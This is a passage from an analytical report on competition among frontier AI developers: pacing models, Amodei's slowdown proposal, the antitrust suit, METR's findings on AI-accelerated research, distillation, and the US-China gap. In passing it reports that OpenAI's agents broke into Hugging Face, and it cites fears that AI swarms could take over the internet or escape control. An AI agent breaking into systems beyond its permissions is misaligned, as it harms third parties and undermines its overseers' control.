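In this model, only the most capable system creates danger, so the leading firm can make everyone safe for a while by staying at the threshold, even if its rival is racing to catch up. When risk is above the upper cutoff, that safety is worth more to the leader than the lead it loses, so it slows down. But if AI is already far above the threshold, the leader keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and leave the firms exposed in the meantime.

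In the model, belief in a bigger prize also widens the range of λ over which perpetual racing is possible. If the firms come to think that a lead matters much more, and α rises to 4 and β to 3, the lower cutoff stays at 0.5 because α − β has not changed, but the upper one doubles to 2. A λ of 1.2, which used to rule out perpetual racing, now permits it. Pacing is still possible too, so the outcome depends more on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety progress has the opposite effect. In the original example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the cutoffs to 0.1 and 0.2.

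These results seem to contradict *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where Tan finds that a shared catastrophe deters nobody. But in Tan's comparison, restraint doesn't make disaster less likely, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader can reduce the danger by slowing down, and each firm can watch the other and respond. Their firms also keep making money while they pace themselves, and the safety threshold keeps rising. Tan's model would apply to a firm that believed its rival would cause the same disaster a month later.

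Fudenberg and Koh's assumption about the leader is the most doubtful, since a laggard with careless safety practices could also cause a disaster. Their model is also too pessimistic because it assumes that firms see a disaster only as lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms cared at all about the harm to everyone else.

### Hidden capabilities

Real firms can't see everything their rivals are doing, because rivals use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by assuming that a new capability becomes visible, and starts to earn money and create danger, only after a delay, L.

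Pacing in the middle range depends on a threat. Each firm keeps to the safe speed as long as the other appears to, and races forever if it sees a breach. If detection is delayed, a firm can race unseen and build up a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival reacts. The rival can race in reply but never recovers the lost ground, so pacing survives only if the delay, L, is short enough. With the values in the table, firms can tolerate a delay about seven times as long when λ is 0.9 as when it is 0.6, because a mutual race is then a worse punishment. Pacing fails for any delay when risk is low, and survives any delay when λ is above the upper cutoff.

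A firm can thus gain by letting outsiders see its unreleased work, even though the industry guards its secrets. The paper suggests using independent evaluators who work inside the companies, such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

### The proposal to pace development

Pressure to slow down grew within the industry in the summer of 2026. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow progress across the frontier, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, as Fortune (2026) reported. Altman, who had paused training after the break-in, said that companies might have to pace development to give society time to "harden".

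Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He warned that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly behaved as OpenAI's, could take over the whole internet. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the sort of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
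3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step is close to what Fudenberg and Koh recommend. Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis said the essay pointed towards the right path. Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed independent auditors too, but did not want a handful of companies to control the technology. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* adds that OpenAI had paused training on GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold. So a company can slow down alone, at least briefly, though OpenAI still launched Astra that month.

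Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would race even if it were sure the others had stopped. The companies' own statements fit a stag hunt better, where each would stop if it were sure the others would too. An article in Lawfare quotes one leading developer as expecting that it would slow or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". But a company gives up nothing by making this offer until others accept it, and one that meant to cheat would say the same.

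Critics questioned both Anthropic's motives and Amodei's argument. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom, but thinks the industry should not police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a slowdown that froze everyone's position would suit it very well. On China, Bauschard objects that Amodei fears AI may escape human control, yet assumes it would obey the Chinese government. That is a fair objection to the claim about domination, though Amodei also expects Chinese projects to risk losing control.

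President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". The state newspaper China Daily compared the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they say that the four companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would have made them, and that subscribers will get less for their money. As evidence, they cite the public replies to Amodei on the day he published. CBS News' *Lawsuit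 says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their central argument, that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

The plaintiffs' lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies govern its safety. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for rules, or even for an exemption from antitrust law.

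Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" that would let companies hold certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Each company can slow down on its own without breaking antitrust law, so the legal risk depends largely on whether the public replies amount to an agreement. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed a rival's essay, but this is weak evidence of an agreement because none of them committed to a particular speed.

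A real pacing agreement would be harder to defend. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back because each expects the other to retaliate if it doesn't, which is also how economists explain the survival of price-fixing cartels. In theory, firms could do this without making a deal. But in the middle range they need some reason to expect restraint from each other, and the natural way to get it is to talk, which the suit makes riskier.

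The four companies being sued, along with Meta and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. They promised safety controls and audits, but the accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan models the effect of such a limit on three laboratories as they take AI from automating machine-learning engineering to outdoing human scientists in every field. When they race, this takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power goes into research, set to suit the laboratories' joint interests, would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 per cent.

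Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent risk from another author's scenario, and sets the strength of competition so that the laboratories in his model race at that speed. His results therefore cannot show that real companies are in such a hurry, but they do suggest what would drive them if they were. Averaged over two methods of calculation, competition for the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the extra risk from racing, and each laboratory's neglect of the harm to the others accounts for the rest. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, competition's share falls to 44 per cent.

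In this model, one company's restraint achieves much less than the common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. More safety work is no substitute for the rule either. If every laboratory kept racing but put a quarter of its computing power into safety, five times the baseline share, the risk would fall only from 75 to about 54 per cent. The accord's audits could bring about some of that work, but each company would still gain as much as before by going faster.

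## How word that AGI is near spreads and what it does to entry

An evaluator who works inside an AI company, as Amodei proposed, can learn three things that the company's rivals would want to know. *Nearness information* is evidence about whether AGI is feasible and how soon somebody could build it. *Know-how* is what a developer needs to build it, such as methods, model weights, data and skills. *Position information* is what competitors know about how far ahead or behind they are.

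A single event can reveal a lot about whether a technology is within reach but little about how to build it or what rivals have. When the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, every government learned that an atomic bomb worked. They learned much less about how to make one, and nothing about how many more the Americans had. News that a technology is within reach matters most to those who have not yet entered a race, because it helps them judge whether there is anything to race for.

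### Restraint, then a sprint

In 2020 Levin and Maas predicted that states would hold back while AGI looked distant and then enter suddenly. Their argument depends on a problem's "surface area", meaning how easily it divides into parts that separate teams can work on at once. If the American government had spent 40 per cent of GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew which problems to spend the money on. As basic research breaks a problem into parts, money starts to buy progress. Levin and Maas say a field is on a "runway" once a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could finish the work within several years.

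Before a government sees a runway to AGI, breaking off cooperation might get it better tools for cyberwarfare, but the much larger gains from AGI remain distant and uncertain. Levin and Maas warn that people who negotiate AI agreements in this period may wrongly expect states to keep showing restraint once they have more to gain by racing. Once a government sees a runway, it also has to assume that its rival sees one. The same evidence therefore raises its estimates of what it could gain and of how likely the rival is to race. Levin and Maas expect this to produce all-out competition even among states that never wanted AGI to dominate others.

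They may be wrong about how sharp the change would be. They concede that a runway might never appear if AGI depends on one last insight that costs almost nothing to apply. They also assume a prisoner's dilemma, whereas in a stag hunt a state that saw the runway would still have to decide how much to trust its rival.

The entry condition shows why nearness should matter so much. In its simple form it treats the race as certain to produce a winner, and soon. Let f be the chance that the project leads to AGI at all, and v the present value of something that will be worth 1 when AGI arrives. If the disaster also requires AGI, then f and v shrink the prize and the danger alike, but the government pays the cost c in any case. It should enter if

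$$f \times v \times [\,p \times d \times (W + L) - r \times K\,] > c$$

Surface area affects d, the amount by which entering raises a government's chance of winning. Take W + L as 100 and c as 0.5, as before, with no added risk of disaster, and discount the future at 5 per cent a year:

| AGI is | Chance the project works | Rise in own chance of winning | Smallest p that justifies entry |
|---|---|---|---|
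| **30 years away** | 20% | 5 points | None |
| **10 years away** | 50% | 15 points | 11% |
| **3 years away** | 90% | 30 points | 2.1% |

A government that gives decisive advantage a 5 per cent chance stays out in the first two rows and enters in the third, though its view of the prize has not changed. It also has less reason to wait when AGI seems near. A one-year delay does little harm to a thirty-year project and may bring better evidence, but it could lose a three-year race.

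If the expression in brackets is negative, entry is not worthwhile however near AGI is, a consequence of the formula that Levin and Maas do not discuss. Suppose entering adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would mean a loss of 100. If d is 30 points, the expression is negative whenever p is below about 3.3 per cent, so a government whose p is 2 per cent should stay out even if AGI is a month away.

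### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942

Physicists discussed fission openly at first. In early 1939 Szilard asked colleagues abroad to stop publishing, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused. In his letter to Roosevelt that August, Einstein described a bomb that a ship would carry into a port because it might be too heavy for an aircraft.

Nobody could say how heavy a bomb would be, because nobody knew the critical mass, the amount of material needed to sustain an explosive chain reaction. Emery-Xu and colleagues take their range of one pound to 44 tons from Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). They give both figures for uranium-235, the isotope that fissions most readily, but the higher one matches a 1939 calculation by the French physicist Francis Perrin for ordinary uranium oxide. If the higher figure is for uranium oxide, the scientists were also unsure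 which material a bomb would need.

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, calculated in early 1940 that about a pound of pure uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb. In July 1941 a British committee code-named MAUD put the amount at about 25 pounds and thought a bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. Both the weight and the date were too optimistic, since the Hiroshima bomb contained about 140 pounds of enriched uranium and was not ready until 1945. But a bomb of roughly that size would fit in an aircraft, and the remaining work was mostly engineering. Roosevelt approved a serious programme three months after the MAUD report.

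Secrecy increased over the same period. American physicists began holding back papers in about 1940, although, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, important results still appeared in journals as late as 1942. Georgi Flerov, a Soviet physicist, looked through foreign journals for responses to his work and noticed that articles on fission had disappeared. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin in April 1942. *reflections on making the atomic bomb* quotes his letter, in which he mocked the main argument against uranium, that it "would be too good if the problem could be solved". The Soviet Union restarted its research that autumn, helped by its spies in Britain.

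Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret these years as a rise in decisiveness, which in their model means how reliably a small lead in performance wins. Extra effort might have achieved nothing while researchers were guessing, but each extra dollar had a more predictable effect once they could forecast the work. This idea is close to Levin and Maas's concept of surface area, and the sequence of growing certainty, secrecy and spending fits both accounts.

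The war makes it harder to tell how much the physics mattered. Roosevelt approved the project two months before Pearl Harbor, but most of the money came afterwards, when Congress would have paid for almost anything that might help win the war. Whether a bomb counted as "near" also depended on the deadline. Germany decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late, but three or four years was soon enough for the Americans, who could expect to still be fighting then or to have a use for the bomb later.

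### ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Much of the evidence that AGI might be near was public before most people acted on it. Levin and Maas listed signs of a runway, including a known relationship between resources and results. They cited the scaling laws that OpenAI researchers published in January 2020, which describe how language models improve with more data and computing power. They said the field might already be on the runway but thought it unlikely. They also noted that training GPT-3, the most startling model of that year, had cost less than the missiles on one fully loaded F-35 fighter and its pilot's helmet combined.

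OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its model was only modestly better than those developers could already pay to use, but anyone could try ChatGPT, and members of company boards did. Within weeks, Microsoft announced that it would invest billions more dollars in OpenAI. New laboratories appeared in 2023, including Musk's xAI, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. ChatGPT therefore probably changed who entered the race, although Musk, for one, had wanted his own laboratory for years.

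Spending rose more slowly. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent about $150 billion on capital investment in 2022 and about the same in 2023, when Amazon was cutting back on warehouses. The total passed $220 billion in 2024. Some of this was a response to customer demand, since ChatGPT had also shown that people would pay for AI. Company accounts do not separate data centres built for today's customers from those built to reach AGI first.

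Fewer newcomers entered the race after DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Investors at first took the model's low cost to mean that AI would need fewer chips, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. American companies carried on with their plans, but they had made several of them before the panic, including the $500 billion Stargate project that OpenAI and its partners announced on 21 January. The change was clearer in China, where Alibaba promised in February to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on computing over three years, more than it had spent in the previous ten. DeepSeek had mainly shown how to build a strong model cheaply and how close China was to the United States, so R1's release is a poor test of how news that AGI is near affects entry.

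Neither event led to a known government crash programme. The heavy spending that Levin and Maas expected from states came from companies instead.

### What METR reported in November 2026

In November 2026, METR published two important pieces of evidence about how near AGI is. One is the length of task that AI can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025, the best models managed tasks of about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that the length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would reach roughly 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, a year later.

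Models do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Sceptics can point to results from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore only a few hours, far below METR's figure of 27. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that mechanically scored benchmarks leave out the mess of real work, and that the gap between forecasts and reality is growing. He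 has a good case that agents are less capable at real work than the benchmarks imply. But the success rate of OpenAI's agents still doubled in seven months, and its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, which suggests that researchers found them useful.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data at the company and interviewed about 15 people there. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which includes unreleased models, the rate of improvement was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according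 to the long quotations in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current speed-up. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess is that about 80 per cent of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Most of the help came from AI assisting people rather than working alone. METR saw no bottleneck likely to halt progress within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the work.

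*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that employees using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. People are bad at judging this, but even if the figure is accurate, overall productivity could have only doubled. If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, all the work together would take about half as long.

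The report shocked some forecasters. Zvi recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his forecast for an AI able to take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. Zvi thinks the forecasters should have changed their forecasts sooner, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least 1.5. Apparently many people believed the news only when an outsider confirmed it.

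### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers that METR worries about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

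Anthropic tried to share information about how near AGI is while keeping its know-how secret, and it only partly succeeded. A competitor who reads the public version does not learn how Anthropic did it, but does learn that AI has probably come close to doubling a leading company's pace, and that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. This helps the competitor decide where to spend money, much as the missing papers helped Flerov.

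Levin and Maas wanted public measures of how near AGI was, to serve as a kind of fire alarm. They recognized that such measures could encourage a sprint, but judged that the benefit outweighed the risk. They thought it better for everyone to study the question openly than for states to do so in private. OpenAI similarly thinks governments should require AI companies to report signs of recursive self-improvement.

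### When nearness prompts restraint

People who see AGI coming may also see more clearly what could go wrong. Amodei is the most prominent example. In 2023 he saw little sense in a pause, but by September 2026 he wanted to slow down, partly because he feared that AI's acceleration could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. After METR's report, Lifland and his colleagues called for a pause or a substantial slowdown. So did Paul Christiano, who thought AI might take over within 6 to 12 months.

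These people were already worried about AI, so their reaction is weak evidence of how a defence ministry would respond. They also cannot stop anyone but themselves. In 1942, just as the bomb was becoming practical, Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicists calculated that this was very improbable and carried on.

Companies' conduct since the summer has been mixed. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* points out that METR's investigation at Anthropic ran until late October, well after Amodei's essay, and still found the faster pace. That is weak evidence of insincerity, because six weeks is a short time in which to slow a large company and his plan for limits required other companies to agree. At OpenAI, the time that researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by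 77 per cent between January and September, with faster growth after the Hugging Face break-in. Fear of what its agents had done evidently changed how OpenAI used its staff, but a company can do more safety work and still stay in the race.

Governments have reacted differently to the same news. Trump dismissed the danger and wanted to win. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's Global Times, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development. The entry condition allows for this disagreement because nearness magnifies whatever is in the brackets. It strengthens the case for entering among those who think the prize outweighs the danger, and the case for staying out among those who think the opposite.

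In a stag hunt, evidence of danger encourages restraint most when each side knows that the other has seen and believes it. Chinese officials can read METR's conclusions, but they cannot examine most of the evidence that persuaded METR, and METR concedes that readers must trust its judgement more than is ideal. By keeping its methods from rivals, Anthropic may also have withheld some of the evidence most likely to convince them that the danger was real.

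## How know-how spreads and what it does to the prize

Anthropic redacted METR's report, but that closed only one of the routes by which know-how leaves a company. Rivals can also hire the company's staff, download any model weights it publishes, train their own models on its models' answers, or steal from it. Even the news that somebody has succeeded helps rivals a little, because they learn which problem is worth the effort.

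### How followers learn

Know-how once spread mostly through published papers. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Leading companies publish much less now, but competitors can often reconstruct a method from very little information. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first of the models that reason at length before they answer, several other laboratories built their own within months, some with several times less computing power. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon matched after the first man ran it.

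Researchers who change jobs take unwritten know-how with them. Yao Shunyu, for example, worked at OpenAI before he joined Tencent. But researchers move in both directions, and the richest companies can outbid the rest. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for lower prices in China.

A company that publishes a model's weights gives away the finished model, but not the data and methods used to make it. Developers had made more than 180,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by April 2026, according to The Cipher Brief. Cursor, an American company, built its coding model on a Chinese open-weight one, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

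The most disputed channel is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. In September 2026 three American security agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu as having done this on an industrial scale, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls the practice the core of these companies' strategy. The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the value of the copied data, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). If the agencies are right, entering the race costs more than it seemed to in January 2025 and depends on having another company's model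 to copy.

Beijing calls the accusations baseless, and Moonshot says its Kimi K3 model owes its gains to a new architecture. In ABP Live's *China's AI Is Catching Up With the US Faster Than Expected*, Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, also plays down distillation's role in Kimi's success and gives more credit to Moonshot's talent and resources.

Theft could transfer secrets all at once. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing documents about the company's AI supercomputers to benefit China. Someone who stole a model's weights would avoid the whole cost of training it, but would still need chips to run it and know-how to build the next one.

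Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a shortage of computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Distillation might let a follower manage with several times less computing power, but that would not close a tenfold gap. Leaders also learn from the followers' papers. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would keep advancing in that time. Copying therefore helps followers stay close to the leaders but does little to help them overtake.

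### How far behind they are

Most estimates of the gap measure how long ago a leading model first did as well as a follower's best model. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a series of Epoch's own measurements.

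| Source | Date (2026) | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CAISI** | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models, in five fields | About 8 months |
| **Epoch AI** | May | The best open-weight and closed models, on an index of many tests | 4 months |
| **AISI** | July | Open-weight and closed models, on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| **Epoch AI** | October | Open-weight and closed models, on hacking | 6 to 7 months |

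CAISI borrows its method from school examinations. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each question at the same time, choosing the values that best fit the pattern of right and wrong answers. The chance that model i solves question j is then

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

On the resulting scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a typical question were more than ten times DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

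AISI compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and some longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step break-in to a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older than it, and on the break-in it matched closed models nearly seven months older. In 2025 AISI had found gaps of 6 to 10 months.

Other estimates fall well outside this range. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, and the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. By late November, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under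 threat as models may fall behind*, the gap could now be as much as nine months, although the index had also changed its method since July.

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. V4 Pro was only about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek chose. CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance and included questions that DeepSeek could not have seen. V4 Pro scored 97 per cent on a mathematics contest, close to GPT-5.5's 100, but only 32 per cent on hacking problems, where GPT-5.5 scored 71. *How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a gap of 8 to 10 months on private ones and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can train towards public tests, sometimes by accident, so the private figures are probably more accurate. They also give some support to CAISI, which The Decoder suspects of having a political agenda.

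The measured gap also depends on timing, because a follower looks closest on the day it releases a model. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, although it had not got any worse, as The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) notes. Trends are just as sensitive to timing. *How far behind are open models?* finds the gap smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a single index, finds it widest, at nearly ten months, with DeepSeek V3, released less than a month before R1.

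Some figures are not in months. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a difference in test scores, calculated by Bloomberg Intelligence, and closing a gap of six per cent could take a few weeks or a year. Nearly all of these comparisons use publicly available models. American companies have stronger unreleased ones, so their real lead is probably longer, by an amount that outsiders can't measure.

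### A steady lead that grows

A lead that stays the same in months can still grow in capability. If capability doubles every T months, a leader that is m months ahead has

$$2^{m/T}$$

times the follower's capability. Take the length of task that a model can complete as the measure of capability. METR's estimate in early 2025 was that this doubled about every seven months, and a six-month lead was then worth a factor of 1.8. At the newer rate of 3.6 months, the same six months are worth a factor of 3.2. To stay as close as before, the follower would have to cut its lag to about three months.

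The fall that AISI measured in the hacking gap may therefore be smaller than it looks. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. At those rates, a lag of 8 months in 2025 and one of 4.7 months in 2026 would both mean that the leaders could complete tasks twice as long as the followers could. However, the second estimate covers the period since late 2024, so it may partly correct the first, in which case the followers did gain ground. Epoch AI expects another advantage for the leaders to become important within a few years, because they can run more of the best AI systems to speed up their own research.

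But a model that can do tasks 3.2 times as long is not 3.2 times as powerful. METR's figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, and it doesn't account for how many copies the owner can run or how much of the important work consists of such tasks. Small differences in skill can also matter a great deal or not at all. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated break-in, against 28.5 for the best American models. On a separate test of attacks on the Chrome browser, the American models gained full control in about 20 of 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none. Even a model that could do much longer tasks would not by that alone enable its owner to find a rival's submarines or meet the other conditions for decisive advantage.

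### Two opposite effects on entry

Fast imitation gives a leader less time to turn its lead into power, so it lowers p, the chance that winning brings a decisive advantage. This discourages everyone from racing. But imitation also makes entry cheaper and gives weaker competitors a better chance of winning, which encourages those who had stayed out to enter.

Leaving aside any risk of disaster, the entry condition is that p × d × (W + L) exceeds the cost, d being the rise in one's own chance of winning. With W + L at 100 again, suppose that copying cuts p from 5 per cent to 1.5, doubles a follower's d and makes its entry five times cheaper:

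| | p | d | Expected gain | Cost | Enters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader, no copying** | 5% | 30 points | 1.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| **Follower, no copying** | 5% | 5 points | 0.25 | 0.5 | No |
| **Leader, fast copying** | 1.5% | 30 points | 0.45 | 0.5 | No |
| **Follower, fast copying** | 1.5% | 10 points | 0.15 | 0.1 | Yes |

On these invented numbers, copying removes the leader's reason to race and gives the follower one. This couldn't last, because if the leader dropped out, the follower would have nothing new to copy. Real leaders also earn money from customers, which gives them a reason to continue, though copying reduces that income. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports one investor's prediction that open models will eventually handle 95 per cent of companies' requests. A leader losing income this way might slow down, or it might stop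 selling its best models and use them only inside the company, where rivals couldn't copy them or see how good they were.

A follower can also copy without trying to win, as in Mueller's "fast follower" strategy. According to The Cipher Brief, China already prefers "good enough" products that it can sell cheaply and quickly. RAND's model of acceleration shows when following makes sense. In the earlier example, accelerating against a slow rival gained a country 16, at an added danger of 10. If easy copying raises what the second country gets from 20 to 80, the gain falls to 4 and accelerating is no longer worth the danger, as long as the rival holds back too.

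Following fails in the one case that believers in decisive advantage care about. If the winner could dominate the world within six months of reaching AGI, a country that was content to be six months behind would have lost. A country that follows is therefore betting against decisive advantage. This is a good bet if the country is unlikely to win anyway, and it can still start racing if the evidence changes.

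### The capable laggard

A follower that hopes to win may become more dangerous as it catches up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that compete to deploy a technology first. Each learns more about the technology over time, partly by luck. At any point a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. The most powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning, but is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. The states' enmity is how much worse it is for a state to lose than to win, and a disaster is always worse than losing.

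A laggard that is far behind holds back, because it would probably lose even if it cut corners. As it gets closer, cutting corners gives it a real chance of winning, and if enmity is high it takes that chance. Once it draws level, it can get the same performance more safely, so it becomes more careful and the shared risk falls. Where enmity is only moderate, the laggard waits until it has caught up before it deploys anything risky, so catching up adds to the danger.

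A simplified version shows why. Let a disaster cost 1 and defeat cost e. Suppose the laggard is certain to lose if it waits, but could deploy at once with a chance w of winning and a chance δ of causing a disaster. It should gamble if

$$(w + \delta) \times e > \delta$$

With δ at 10 per cent and w at 30 per cent, the laggard gambles if defeat is more than a quarter as bad as a disaster. If it is so far behind that w is only 2 per cent, it gambles only if defeat is more than 83 per cent as bad.

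By this account, a leak of know-how is most dangerous when it gives a hostile rival enough to compete but too little to make it careful. China's companies, several months behind, might be in that position if Beijing thought defeat would be a disaster, though there is little sign yet that it does. The model also assumes that a state gets better at control as it gets better at performance. Distillation could make that assumption false, since a company that trains on the answers of a rival's model may gain abilities without learning how to keep them safe.

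### Attempts to stop the spread

Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation, and both it and OpenAI have tightened their defences. The defences seem to work, at least for a time. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, they are part of why Zhipu missed its November date for GLM-5.5. But Moonshot has reportedly begun to copy Google and Meta because Anthropic and OpenAI have become harder to copy. Defences at two companies do limited good if others at the frontier are easier to learn from.

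American chip controls restrict access to computing power, which nobody can copy. The November 2026 rule requires a licence when data centres abroad provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad. According to unnamed insiders, it expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all of that rented power, and its next flagship could slip to the middle of 2027. The rule is too new to have shown its effect.

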